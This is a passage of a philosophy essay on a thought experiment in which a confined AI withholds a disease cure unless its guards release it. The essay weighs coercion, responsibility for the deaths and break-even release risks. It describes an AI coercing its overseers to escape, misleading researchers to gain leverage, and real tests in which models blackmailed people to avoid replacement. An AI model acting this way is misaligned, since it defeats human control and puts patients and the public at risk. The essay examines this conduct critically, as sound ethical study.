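The wrong may lie more in whose job it is to prevent the deaths than in the choice the guards face. White's *On the Moral Objection to Coercion* (2017) compares a private investigator with a police detective. Each tells you that she won't investigate the theft of your jewels unless you pay her $1,000. Only the investigator may say this, because the detective has a duty to investigate. If the detective demands money, she makes you responsible for ensuring that she does her job.

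White thinks that we are each responsible for making sure our own conduct is permissible, and that coercive threats in general are wrong because the people who make them refuse this responsibility and leave it to the people they threaten. Those who make the threats remain responsible too, so more than one party may have to answer for the result. By contrast, if a friend warns you that Ralph will punch anyone who mentions his nose, you have a reason to keep quiet, but your friend hasn't handed you any of his own responsibility.

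This account suits a case with three parties. White describes a mugger who will kill a bystander unless you hand over your money. What you do with your money is normally your own business, but now you can't decide about it without also deciding whether the bystander lives. Similarly, the guards should decide whether to release the AI by asking whether it is dangerous and whether it has a right to be free, but the AI's proposal forces them to decide at the same time whether another 1,000 people will die tomorrow.

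If the AI owes the patients the cure, it is like the police detective. The proposal is also wrongful in that case under Haksar and Berman's test, but White can explain why the guards have a complaint as well as the patients. The guards have to release the AI to get it to do what it should already be doing.

White's account also covers threats to do something permissible, which the moral baseline and Haksar and Berman's test miss. He imagines a writer who threatens to burn the only copy of his manuscript unless a woman goes on a date with him. The writer is free to burn it, but his career is his responsibility, and he shouldn't make it hers. Similarly, a blackmailer who might be permitted to tell a woman's husband about her affair is responsible for considering whether telling him would do enough good to justify the pain. If he asks her for money instead, he makes the decision depend on whether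 she pays.

The example closest to the standard case is Feinberg's millionaire, which White discusses in a note. Even if the millionaire has no duty to pay for the child's operation, White thinks it would be objectionable for him to consider paying and then let the decision depend on whether the mother sleeps with him. By telling her this, he makes her feel accountable for whether her child gets the operation, and arguably she shouldn't have to feel that way. White claims only that, so far as we agree with this criticism, we should regard the proposal as objectionably coercive.

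The AI also makes a life-or-death decision depend on something unrelated to the people who might die. Releasing it wouldn't make the cure safer or cheaper, or the patients more deserving. So on White's account, the guards could object to the proposal even if the AI were entitled to remain silent.

The private investigator, too, helps only if she is paid, and nobody objects to that, so White needs a way to tell which reasons for refusing to help are acceptable. Charging a fee for the investigator's time seems acceptable, while demanding sex in return for a child's operation does not. Disclosing the cure takes the AI almost no time, so it can't easily compare its demand to a fee. But people who think the AI may trade its discoveries as it likes will probably find its reason for refusing acceptable too.

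### Does the AI only add an option?

So far I have assumed that the AI puts the guards in a difficult position. Someone defending the AI could say that the disease put them there. Before the proposal, the guards could only keep the AI confined while patients died, and now they can also release it and save the patients. The AI hasn't taken any option away, and it is hard to see how giving people another choice could coerce them.

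This objection is strong against Bazargan, whose definition requires the coercer to close off the option of avoiding both harms. The villain in the hostage case does this, because the fifty hostages would have been safe if left alone. But the AI in the standard case does not, because the guards never had a way to cure the patients while keeping it confined.

The obvious reply is that the option did exist, but only the AI could choose it. The AI could send the formula at any time and remain in confinement, which would save the patients without putting anyone else at risk. The guards can't cure the patients without releasing the AI because it has chosen to withhold the formula until they do. Bazargan similarly argues that a coercer can avoid both harms, while the victim can avoid only one.

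We can test this reply on the lost bomb, which the bomb-maker couldn't have found by himself. The woman's proposal also gives him an option he didn't have before. She would still be doing something seriously wrong if she asked him for $100 instead of asking him to kill someone, so her proposal isn't wrong only because of the killing. Her wrong is worse because he had no other way of finding the bomb.

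Still, the reply needs more than the fact that the AI could have given the cure away. A baker could give bread away too, but he doesn't blackmail customers by charging for it. White gives a similar example. If I threaten to pour beer on your head when you sit at the bar, you can't both sit there and stay dry. Taking the last stool removes the same combination of options, but only the threat wrongs you. So even if the AI prevents the guards from having both a cure and a confined AI, we need some further reason to think that it shouldn't.

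The duty of easy rescue provides that reason, if the AI has such a duty. White's objection to letting the patients' lives depend on an unrelated demand might provide another. If neither reason applies, the defender is right that the AI has only added an option.

An added option can still change what the guards are free to do. Suppose you are watching a man drown and can't help him. If someone throws you a rope, you can no longer stand there innocently, but it would be strange to complain about that, since the man might now live. If the stranger holds on to the rope until you promise to do something dangerous for him, however, you do have a complaint about the condition he set. Similarly, the guards can welcome the existence of a cure and still object to the condition the AI attaches to it.

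### How the four cases come out

Suppose that releasing the AI carries some risk to outsiders, but that the expected harm is smaller than the harm from the disease. (If it were greater, none of the four proposals would be moral coercion on Bazargan's definition.)

In the standard case, the proposal is moral blackmail if the AI has a duty to disclose the cure, and it probably has that duty if it is a moral agent. If it has no such duty, the proposal is at most partial moral coercion, although on White's account the guards still have a complaint about the AI's reason for staying silent.

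The changed-terms case is a clearer example of moral blackmail, because the AI can't say that it has only added an option. The guards were going to get the cure without releasing the AI, and the AI took that possibility away to use their concern for the patients to get itself released. But if the AI owes the patients nothing, Bazargan would have to call the coercion partial, however closely it otherwise resembles full coercion.

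In the obstruction case, the AI has closed off the option by misleading the people who would have found a cure. If it did so to gain power over the guards, its conduct fits all the definitions. It might not need to make a demand. If it ruined the other research and then let the guards discover that only a released AI could finish the work in time, that would be passive moral coercion, like using human shields. But if it misled the researchers for an unrelated reason and thought of bargaining later, its offence against the guards is exploiting the damage without repairing it.

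The wronged-prisoner case is different because the guards ought to release the AI anyway. Bazargan discusses a racist who could easily save someone from a flood but believes he shouldn't. Another person threatens to devote his own life to charity for the victim's race unless the racist saves the victim. The threat uses the racist's aims against him, but it doesn't wrong him, because he already has a duty to save the victim and others may enforce it. If the guards have a similar duty to release the AI, they can't complain that it is using their conscience to make them do so.

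The same idea appears in Lai's *Sit-ins, Blockades, and Lock-ons* (2024), which is about whether protesters commit moral blackmail. Protesters who chain themselves to machinery make it wrong to switch the machinery on. Lai argues that this can be justified if the protesters only add a further reason to do what their targets already have decisive reason to do. The wronged AI could say that it is only adding such a reason. If so, Keller's definition would exclude its proposal because it covers only wrongful strategies, but Colburn's could still include it.

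White's account gives the AI limited support. He thinks it may be acceptable to tell an adulterer that you will inform her husband unless she confesses to him herself, because the husband learns the truth either way, so the demand is compatible with taking the decision about whether to tell him seriously. But releasing the AI and withholding the cure serve no common purpose, since the injustice of its confinement is a good reason for the guards to free it but not for patients to go untreated.

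The patients may therefore have a complaint even if the guards don't. Bazargan holds that moral coercion can be wrongful because of what it does to the third parties whose welfare the coercer uses as leverage, whether or not it also wrongs the person under pressure. Lai (2026), writing about extortion in resistance to injustice, argues that targets who already have a duty to meet resisters' demands can be responsible for harm they bring on themselves by refusing. That may be an answer to guards who complain about their own losses, but not to the patients, who aren't the ones refusing. Unlike protesters who risk their own bodies by chaining themselves to machinery, the AI would be risking the lives of people who never confined it.

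## If the guards refuse, who is responsible for the deaths?

Suppose the guards refuse and another 1,000 people die the next day. The guards could have prevented those deaths just by releasing the AI, but the AI could also have prevented them just by sending a message. Pointing out what the other side could have done therefore does little to settle who is responsible.

"Who is responsible?" can mean who caused the deaths, who deserves blame for them, or who owes something to the patients' families. The answers can differ. A careful driver who hits a child running into the road has caused an injury but doesn't deserve blame, and parents may have to pay for a window that their toddler broke.

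### Who caused the deaths?

In the standard case, the patients die of a disease that neither the AI nor the guards gave them. They would live if the AI disclosed the cure or if the guards released the AI, and either act alone would be enough. Courts often ask whether a death would have occurred but for what someone did or failed to do. By that test, the AI's silence and the guards' refusal are both causes of the deaths.

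Some philosophers deny that failing to act can cause anything. *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation* (Stark, 2025) discusses the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who thinks an omission is literally nothing and so can't cause a death, any more than absent elephants make grass grow. Moore would say that when we apply the but-for test to omissions, we are testing for responsibility, not causation.

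The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré took the opposite view. If a gardener agrees to water flowers but doesn't, and they die, "lack of water" is an unsatisfying explanation because we want to know why the gardener did nothing. Stark replies that this may show only that we hold the gardener responsible, which Moore could accept.

But Stark also thinks that Moore's view leaves out too much. When a gunman shoots someone through the heart, the heart stops and the victim dies because no oxygen reaches the brain. If an absence could never be part of a causal chain, the gunman wouldn't have caused the death. Philosophers call such cases double prevention, because the bullet prevents the heart from preventing the brain's death.

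The obstruction case has the same structure. The AI's wrong answers stopped researchers who would have stopped the disease, so the AI has done more than let the patients die. Stark mentions a similar English case, in which a man assaulted someone who turned out to have a life-threatening illness, and the injuries made it unsafe for doctors to operate. The illness killed the victim, but it is plausible to hold the attacker responsible because he kept the doctors from treating it.

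The AI can disclose the cure without leaving confinement, so the guards don't prevent a rescue by keeping it there. They would be preventing one if the AI were willing to make the cure but needed laboratory equipment that they refused to let it use.

So in the standard case both sides let people die and neither kills anyone. Most people think it is worse to do harm than to allow it, other things being equal, but this can't tell us whether the AI or the guards are more to blame when both only allow it. (It matters more to the choice between refusing and agreeing, since guards who release a dangerous AI help to bring about whatever it does next.)

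The guards and the AI differ in their intentions. Bazargan assumes, as many philosophers do, that harming people intentionally is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect, and a similar distinction seems to apply to allowing harm. The guards refuse in spite of the deaths. The AI may not want anyone to die either, but its plan works only if refusing is deadly, so it uses the prospect of the deaths to get the guards to agree.

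### Are we responsible for whatever we could have prevented?

Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Smart defends and Williams attacks the best-known version of this view, which measures outcomes by how well off they leave everyone. Williams argues that consequentialists are committed to "negative responsibility", meaning that we are just as responsible for what we allow or fail to prevent as for what we bring about. On this view, if I choose not to do something, knowing that the outcome will be worse if I don't, I am responsible for that worse outcome, even if it comes about through somebody else's decision.

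By this standard, the guards are responsible for the deaths if releasing the AI would have been better overall, but not if release would have done more harm than the disease. The AI is responsible either way, because it could have saved the patients while staying confined, which would have been better than either outcome it left to the guards. If the AI appeals to negative responsibility to blame the guards, it must therefore accept at least as much blame itself.

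Williams's best-known case against the doctrine is about a botanist called Jim, who arrives by accident in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one captive himself. If he accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he declines, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The captives beg Jim to accept, and he cannot overpower the soldiers.

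Utilitarians say Jim should obviously shoot. Williams thinks this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. If Jim refuses, the captives' relatives can truthfully tell him that he could have prevented the deaths, but he won't have made Pedro shoot anyone. If the captain told Jim, "Your refusal leaves me no alternative," he would be lying, and so would an AI that said this to the guards.

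Williams's argument rests on whose plans an outcome belongs to, not on the difference between action and inaction, which he considers too unclear to decide hard cases. So the comparison with Pedro can hold even though Pedro fires a gun and the AI only stays silent. The AI carries out its plan to get free by staying silent, just as the captain and Pedro carry out theirs by shooting.

Williams also argues that utilitarianism threatens people's integrity, meaning their ability to act on the commitments they have built their lives around. Anyone who can change the consequences of Jim's choices can change what utilitarianism requires of him, and the AI has this power over the guards. If it can make the consequences of confinement bad enough, utilitarianism requires someone who has spent a career keeping dangerous machines confined to abandon that commitment.

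This doesn't mean that Jim should refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) warns against reading the story as a simple counterexample to utilitarianism, because Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim. He objected to how utilitarians reach the answer and to their finding it obvious. His argument lets the guards insist that the AI is responsible for its own silence, but they still have to explain why they refused the offer that would have ended it.

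Consequentialists can reply that Jim's reluctance is self-indulgent, since it seems squeamish to worry about keeping one's own hands clean when nineteen lives are at stake. Williams answers that this charge works only on people who already treat their moral feelings as unpleasant experiences to be weighed against other people's pain. If Jim feels terrible because he thinks killing the captive would be wrong, calling him squeamish doesn't show that he is mistaken. The charge also fits most guards badly, because they may be refusing out of fear for other people's safety, which a consequentialist has to take seriously.

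Another reply is that negative responsibility implies less about blame than it seems to. Williams uses "responsible" in a modest sense, for what people must take into account when deciding what to do. His co-author Smart dismissed the notion of "the responsibility" for an event as "a piece of metaphysical nonsense" and thought we should ask whom it would be useful to blame. It might be useful to blame the AI severely, if that discouraged it from trying again, and to blame the guards only mildly. A consequentialist can therefore say that the guards should have agreed without saying that they are as bad as the AI.

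### Whose choice came last?

The law often treats a later free choice as shifting responsibility. In Hart and Honoré's standard account, a person's free, deliberate and informed decision can relieve others of responsibility even if their earlier conduct made the decision possible. English courts have held, for example, that someone who supplies drugs doesn't cause an overdose if the user freely decides to inject them. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support in experimental psychology for the account's two main principles, one about choices and the other about abnormal events.

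If whoever makes the last free choice is responsible for the deaths, then the AI is responsible, because after the guards refuse, it still chooses every day to withhold the cure. The AI might argue that responsibility shifted to the guards because they refused after it made its proposal, but its choices to withhold the cure come later still.

It isn't clear, though, that someone can take over responsibility by withholding help. Stark imagines an attacker who slashes a man with a knife. The wound becomes infected, and the hospital doctor, the victim's sworn enemy, declines to give him the antibiotics that would have saved him. The legal theorist Andrew Simester thinks that the attacker and the doctor both caused the death, and that the doctor's failure can't relieve the attacker of responsibility, because "one cannot break causal chains by failing to break them".

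Stark agrees that the attacker may still be a cause, but thinks the law could ask separately whether it is fair to hold him responsible for the death. A failure to help might then relieve an earlier wrongdoer if two conditions hold:

- The person who failed to help had a duty to do so.
- The failure was either not reasonably foreseeable or the result of a free, deliberate and informed decision.

The hostile doctor may meet both conditions. Medical mistakes are foreseeable, so a doctor who forgets to give a poisoned patient the antidote doesn't meet the second, and the poisoner remains responsible.

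This dispute hardly applies to the standard case, because nobody wrongfully started the disease and so there is no earlier wrongdoer to relieve of responsibility. In the obstruction case, the earlier wrongdoer is the AI that misled the researchers. It is in the attacker's position, and the guards who then refuse to release it are in the doctor's. On Simester's view, nothing the guards do can relieve the AI of responsibility.

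The guards probably aren't responsible for the deaths on Stark's view either. If releasing the AI is dangerous, they may have no duty to do it. Their refusal is foreseeable, since the AI asked for something that guards exist to prevent, and it's hard to call their decision free when the AI has arranged for every alternative to be bad. The AI also has a weaker excuse than the attacker in one respect, because it can still provide the cure, while he can't treat the wound once he has made it.

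Stark uses the duty condition to explain a real case. A man stabbed a Jehovah's Witness, who refused a blood transfusion because of her faith and died. The English Court of Appeal upheld his manslaughter conviction. Stark thinks the best reason for doing so is that she had no legal duty to accept the transfusion, so her refusal wasn't the kind of omission that could relieve him of responsibility. Guards with no duty to release the AI are in a similar position, although their refusal risks other people's lives rather than their own.

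### Two bombs in an alley

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers typically think that coercion reduces its target's responsibility. Bazargan disagrees, arguing from two cases that differ in only one respect.

In the first case, thirty children have wandered into a dead-end alley. A woman is standing near them, and an innocent man is a few metres beyond her. A villain on the roof wants to kill the man but can't get a clear shot at him, so she throws a bomb towards the children. She expects the woman to grab it and throw it in the only other direction, towards the man. The woman does so, and the man dies. In the second case, there is no villain. A bomb left over from a war rolls off the roof, and everything else happens the same way.

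The woman may not know which case she is in, because all she sees is a bomb falling from above. Bazargan thinks it would be strange to call her less responsible for the man's death when a villain threw the bomb. Her responsibility is limited in both cases because she had few options and didn't intend to kill him. Whether someone took away her options on purpose makes no further difference.

The villain is more responsible than the woman, because the villain could have avoided both harms and the woman could avoid only one. Bazargan thinks this determines who should bear the burden of preventing or repairing the harm. If the man's family can get compensation from the villain, they should seek it there rather than from the woman. If they can't, the woman may have to pay even if she had a duty to throw the bomb, because the man had done nothing to lose his right not to be killed.

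Both cases are about someone who does what the villain wants, but similar reasoning seems to apply to guards who refuse. In an accidental version of their choice, the AI has no plans, but a technical fault means that opening the file with the cure would also set it loose. The guards would have to weigh the patients against the danger. If they would deserve blame for leaving the file closed, then an AI deliberately arranging the same choice wouldn't by itself excuse them.

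However, the comparison is imperfect because the woman in the alley needn't know about the villain, whereas the guards know exactly what the AI is doing. This knowledge could give them reasons to refuse that they wouldn't have if the problem were a technical fault. Bazargan's cases show that coercion makes no difference when its target is unaware of it, but they are weaker evidence about targets who know. He thinks moral coercion gives people an additional reason to refuse, but he treats that reason as affecting what they may do, not how responsible they are for it.

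If the families are owed anything, their first claim is against the AI. It may have no money, but it could disclose the cure, which would at least stop the losses from growing. If the AI won't compensate them, the guards' liability depends on whether refusing to release it wronged the patients. If release would have endangered many other people, the patients probably had no right to it. But if the AI was obviously harmless and the guards refused out of stubbornness, the families would have a claim against them.

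### What it would have cost each side

How much we blame people for not preventing a death depends partly on what they would have had to give up or risk to prevent it. The AI would have lost its means of bargaining if it had given the cures away, while the guards, by accepting its offer, would have exposed everyone to whatever it did next, including people who had no say in the decision.

In the standard case, the guards would be risking far more by giving in than the AI would. The AI has no claim to the freedom it is bargaining for, whereas the guards would be gambling with other people's lives. Unless the guards have good evidence that the AI is safe, it deserves far more blame for the deaths than they do. If they have such evidence, releasing the AI might require no more than breaking a rule and looking weak, and they would deserve serious blame as well.

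Blaming the guards more wouldn't mean blaming the AI less. If two adults stand at opposite sides of a pond and watch a child drown, although either could easily wade in, the presence of one doesn't halve the other's blame. A hundred more onlookers wouldn't reduce each person's blame to about 1% either. White's account of threats can likewise leave both sides responsible.

Unlike blame, compensation for a family's lost income has a fixed total, so whatever the AI pays reduces what the guards owe. Arguments over who is responsible for the deaths easily go wrong by treating blame the same way. The guards can admit that they might have saved the patients without making the AI any less to blame, and the AI can't reduce its own blame by proving that the guards were cowards.

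### The four cases

Colburn distinguishes two kinds of responsibility, which help explain why a refusal can matter so much and still deserve little blame. According to Chokvasin's review, explanatory responsibility concerns who played a crucial role in bringing something about, and evaluative responsibility concerns what follows morally, which may include blame or a debt. Colburn thinks people under moral blackmail can sometimes have explanatory responsibility without evaluative responsibility. When a robbery victim hands over her wallet, we can't explain how the robber got it without mentioning her decision, but we don't blame her for the loss.

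Chokvasin objects that some people willingly accept full responsibility for choices they made under this kind of pressure. For example, the most senior guard might announce that the decision to refuse was his alone. Colburn would presumably say it is still unfair to hold the decision against him. Either way, his announcement can't change what the AI did, so it can't relieve the AI of any responsibility.

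In the standard case, any complete explanation of the deaths includes both the guards' refusal and the AI's silence. If the guards had good reason to fear the AI, most of the blame is the AI's, because it had a safe way to save everyone and chose not to use it.

In the changed-terms case, the AI has stopped giving answers it used to give, while the guards are acting as they always have. Hart and Honoré's principle about abnormal events would therefore lead us to pick out the AI's silence as the cause of the deaths. This doesn't by itself make the AI more to blame, but if hospitals gave up their own research because they relied on its answers, the AI also helped to create the danger.

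The AI in the obstruction case bears the most responsibility, because its wrong answers helped to cause the deaths and it then refused to repair the damage. But if the guards knew that the AI was harmless and let people die to punish it for lying, the patients' families would have a complaint against the guards as well as the AI.

In the wronged-prisoner case, much of the blame shifts to the guards. Jim and the woman in the alley could prevent one harm only by causing another. If the AI is safe, these guards can avoid both harms by releasing it, which would save the patients and end the injustice. Bazargan measures responsibility by the options people have, and by that measure these guards are much more responsible than those in the standard case. If the deaths continue, the guards may owe something to the AI as well as to the families.

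If the guards wrongly confined the AI, they deserve much of the blame for the deaths, but the AI may share it. The AI also failed the patients if it still owed them the cure, but not if the injustice freed it from that duty. The case is harder if the AI is dangerous, because the guards would again be choosing between saving the patients and protecting everyone else, though they would still be responsible for wrongly confining it.

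### If the AI can't be blamed

If the AI isn't a moral agent, nobody can deserve blame for its silence in the way a person who withheld the cures would. That doesn't make the guards more blameworthy, because they had the same options and the same reasons, and blame that can't fall on the AI doesn't have to fall on someone else. But the families can no longer treat the AI as the party that should pay first. Although somebody built the AI, its role in the deaths is otherwise more like that of the bomb that rolled off the roof.

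If the AI is not an agent, its developers can't claim that its free choice relieved them of responsibility. Stark discusses a New Zealand case in which a man assaulted a woman and left her unconscious, or nearly so, below the tide line on a beach, where she drowned. The incoming tide did not shift responsibility away from him, because it was foreseeable and was not anyone's choice. Likewise, the developers of an AI that is no more an agent than the tide are responsible for what it could foreseeably do. In published tests, models have blackmailed people to avoid replacement, so the developers could hardly call a bargaining AI unforeseeable.

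However, the man on the beach made the woman's situation much worse. In the standard case, the developers didn't make the patients worse off, because the patients would have died of the disease even if nobody had built the AI. The complaint against the developers is that they failed to build an AI that would share what it found, or failed to keep access to its results. This complaint is weaker against a company that built the AI to design bridges and didn't know it was working on medicine than against a public laboratory with a duty to serve patients.

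In the obstruction case, the developers supplied a tool that misled the people looking for a cure, so they are much more like the man on the beach. How much blame they deserve depends on what they knew and how carefully they tested the tool. In the changed-terms case, they may be at fault for encouraging hospitals to depend on a single source with no guarantee that it would continue.

If the AI is a moral agent, its developers can argue, like the drug supplier, that it made a free decision after they acted. We usually accept a similar argument from parents whose adult children commit crimes, but parents have far less control over a child's character than developers have over an AI's training. The excuse would be weak for a company that rewarded its AI for driving hard bargains. One party's blame need not reduce another's, so the company could be seriously at fault even if the AI was too.

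The people who set the guards' orders may also share responsibility. Suppose a board told the guards never to release the AI, whatever it offered. The board decided this before the AI said anything, so its order explains the deaths at least as well as the guards' refusal does. The board may also have had options that the guards lacked, such as paying for a second research team or having someone inspect the AI's work before the AI could bargain. Bazargan holds that responsibility depends on one's options, which would make the board more responsible than the guards.

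The order doesn't fully excuse the guards. Williams thought it was bad faith to suppose that a person's role could adequately describe his responsibilities, and he doubted that anyone would let Jim say that the captives were none of his business. The guards also have the authority to grant the AI's demand, so an order from the board gives them more to lose by doing so but doesn't make it impossible. They can reasonably give the order a lot of weight, because the board may know about dangers that they don't. But if they discover that the AI is harmless and keep enforcing the order without telling the board, they are to blame for the deaths that follow.

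## When may the guards refuse?

People can do wrong without deserving much blame. So even guards who would bear little of the blame for the deaths need to know whether they may refuse. We can start by comparing how many people would die under each choice.

### The break-even risk

Suppose the disease kills 1,000 people a day and other researchers would find the cure in ten years. Accepting the AI's proposal then saves 1,000 × 365 × 10 = 3.65 million people. Suppose also that the AI, once free, might kill everyone alive, which is about 8 billion people. If the probability of that is p, release costs p × 8 billion lives on average, and the two choices are equally bad when

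p = 3.65 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 1 in 2,200.

If the risk is lower than that, releasing the AI leads to fewer expected deaths than refusing. If other researchers would find the cure in only two years, accepting the offer saves 730,000 people, and the break-even risk falls to about 1 in 11,000.

The average person's chance of dying of the disease before other researchers cure it is also 1 in 2,200, so at break-even, release is just as likely to kill a randomly chosen person as the disease is.

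The case stipulates that the cure is certain to work. If it had only a 50% chance of working, it would save half as many people on average, and the break-even risk would halve too. Testing also takes time. According to an article in Transformer, a publication about AI, more intelligence can't remove this delay, because finding out whether a cancer treatment keeps patients in remission for five years takes five years. Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about drug development, points out in the article that making a drug more likely to work doesn't make it faster to prove that it does. When the article appeared, no drug labelled as an AI discovery had reached the market.

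The table assumes that "ten years" and "two years" are the times until the other researchers' cure is ready for use.

| Other researchers' cure | The AI's cure | Lives saved by accepting | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | Certain to work, ready now | 3.65 million | 1 in 2,200 |
| Ten years | 50% likely to work, ready now | 1.83 million | 1 in 4,400 |
| Ten years | Certain to work, three years of trials | 2.56 million | 1 in 3,100 |
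| Ten years | 50% likely to work, three years of trials | 1.28 million | 1 in 6,300 |
| Two years | Certain to work, ready now | 730,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Two years | Certain to work, three years of trials | None | No risk is worth taking |

Slow trials would delay the other researchers' cure as well as the AI's. If the researchers need ten years to find a cure and either cure takes three years to test, accepting the AI's offer still prevents ten years of deaths. If biology is hard enough, they may need far longer than ten years, and refusing would then lead to more deaths. On the other hand, people who can build one AI that finds the cure can probably build another.

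The guards will have more trouble estimating the risk of release. Suppose half their advisers put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100 and the other half at 1 in 100,000. If the guards trust both groups equally, they should use the average, about 1 in 200, which is eleven times the break-even risk of 1 in 2,200. The average would be about the same if the second group put the chance at zero. Even if the guards could stage trial releases, they would need about 6,600 without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk was below break-even.

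Guards who think the risk is above break-even have a simple reason to refuse, since they expect release to lead to more deaths than refusal would. They can't also say that the AI is morally coercing them in Bazargan's sense, which requires that the harm the coercer wants be the lesser one. It is harder to say whether they may refuse when the risk is below break-even.

### Why Bostrom accepts much higher risks

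The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gets a far higher figure for a choice that looks similar. He asks whether to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, when the launch might kill everyone at once. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. A successful launch could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy as long as

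(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. Bostrom therefore compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

The guards can't use this figure, because superintelligence in Bostrom's model extends everyone's life by centuries, whereas the AI is proposing to cure only one disease. In the same model, curing a disease that kills 365,000 of 8 billion people a year adds 27 days to the average remaining life of 40 years. Even if nobody else ever found the cure, the highest acceptable risk would be about 0.18%, or 1 in 550.

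A free AI might go on to cure many other diseases, and counting those benefits would raise the acceptable risk enormously. But the AI hasn't offered them, and its conduct so far gives the guards little reason to expect it to give away more cures. The guards might also get the same benefits later, from a safer system or from this one after they have studied it.

Bostrom's more detailed models are about this kind of delay. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system and can probe it under controlled conditions, and in many of his scenarios it is best to pause for months or a few years at that stage. The guards already have such a system. Suppose the risk of release is 1 in 2,500, slightly below break-even, and a year of study would halve it. Permanent refusal would lead to 3.65 million deaths, and immediate release would lead to 3.2 million on average.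 If the guards waited a year before releasing the AI, 365,000 patients would die during the wait and the release would lead to 1.6 million deaths on average, for a total of just under 2 million. So even when immediate release is better than permanent refusal, waiting can be better than either, provided the AI's proposal stays open.

Bostrom doesn't claim that his models support any particular policy, and he counts only people who are alive now. But if everyone dies, future people will never be born. If we also count, say, 80 billion of them, the break-even risk falls from 1 in 2,200 to about 1 in 24,000. People disagree about whether to count those who may never exist, but guards who count them will refuse far more often.

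Adding up lives also ignores who gains and who loses. A patient who will otherwise die this year gains by accepting almost any risk, while someone who will never catch the disease can only lose. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, and that giving priority to people who are worse off favours launching sooner. This would give the guards a reason to accept a risk somewhat above break-even.

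But not everyone who could benefit from a cure wants it whatever the consequences. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley, has a genetic mutation that gives her roughly a one in four chance of breast cancer. Transformer quotes her as writing, "I will wait a little longer for a cure", if that lets society approach AI more carefully. She can make that choice for herself, but not for patients who will die waiting.

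### Refusing to be used

Suppose the risk is below break-even and the AI's proposal is moral coercion. Bazargan thinks that people in the guards' position have a limited permission to refuse to be used in this way. When they compare the two harms, they may treat the fact that they are being used as an extra reason not to give in. If the harms are close enough, this can make refusing permissible even though it leads to a worse result overall.

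He doesn't say how close the harms must be. If the risk is 1 in 2,500, the guards are comparing an average of 3.2 million deaths with 3.65 million. Those numbers are close as a ratio, but they differ by 450,000 people. If the risk is 1 in a million, the average falls to 8,000 deaths, and no limited permission to refuse could cover a gap that large.

The permission also depends on the AI wronging the guards. They wouldn't have it if a technical fault had forced the same choice on them. They probably don't have it in the wronged-prisoner case either, because an AI doesn't wrong them by pressing them to do what they already owe it. Those guards would need to justify refusing by the danger instead.

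Bazargan's second argument is meant to explain why giving in to coercion seems to let evil succeed. Bazargan argues that someone coerced into causing a death that the coercer intends should count it as heavily as an intentional killing, even if she only foresees it. This could matter to guards who suspect that the AI wants to get out to attack people. It doesn't help guards who only fear an accident, since nobody would intend those deaths. Bazargan also doesn't give the extra weight to harms that someone merely stands by and allows. Guards who open the door do more than stand by, but less than someone who kills people herself.

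The patients could object that the guards are protecting their own dignity by letting other people die. Bazargan himself calls the duty not to be used "fundamentally a self-regarding duty". The patients would lose just as much if the guards refused because they thought the AI's terms were unfair.

### Acting for people who haven't agreed

The guards can reply that they hold their power on behalf of other people, so they aren't thinking of their own dignity. A trustee who manages a child's inheritance may not give it to famine relief, however many lives that would save, because the money isn't hers to give. Similarly, the guards might say that they have no right to risk the public's safety.

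If the guards act for everyone, they also act for the 3.65 million patients who will die if they refuse. The comparison with the trustee therefore works better for guards with a narrower job, such as protecting the people of one country when most of the patients live elsewhere.

Keller points out that a professional duty can grow into a special relationship with obligations beyond the original job, and that outsiders can sometimes control how this happens. Before making its demand, the AI could encourage the guards to visit hospitals or answer patients' letters, so that they came to owe particular patients more than their job required. A laboratory that expected this might give the decision to people who had never met a patient, but those people would also find it easier to ignore the patients' side.

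The guards' role as trustees may mean only that they shouldn't decide alone. They could take the question to a government that answers to at least some of the people at risk. But a three-month public debate would lead to 90,000 deaths, so the government should decide how it will handle such a proposal before any AI makes one.

The lack of consent is also the biggest difference between this case and Bostrom's surgery analogy. A heart patient agrees to the operation and takes the risk himself, whereas guards who release the AI impose a risk on 8 billion people, most of whom don't have the disease and haven't consented. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom responds to Bostrom as one of the people at risk. He is 58, worries that AI might kill him before he reaches 65, and calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

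Still, we can't require everyone's consent to every risk. Airlines don't ask everyone who lives under a new flight path, and the patients haven't agreed to die for other people's safety either. We could ask instead what people would agree to before they knew who would fall ill. Each would have a 1 in 2,200 chance of dying of the disease, so release would improve everyone's chances if it carried a smaller risk than that. This argument is good for someone who might still catch the disease, but weaker for people who know they can't. It also shows only that people would have agreed to the risk, not that they did.

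If the risk is 1 in a million, guards who refuse because nobody consented to it are letting about one person in 2,200 die to spare everyone else that risk. The patients could fairly say that the guards are sacrificing them to a principle, so the guards need to show that the principle protects someone.

### Refusal as a policy

The guards might argue that giving in would encourage more demands. Governments have long said the same about paying ransoms. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jenkins (2018) asks whether a few hostages should die now to protect many other people later. He describes how Brazil's government released 15 prisoners to get back the American ambassador, whom guerrillas had kidnapped in 1969, and later released 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one.

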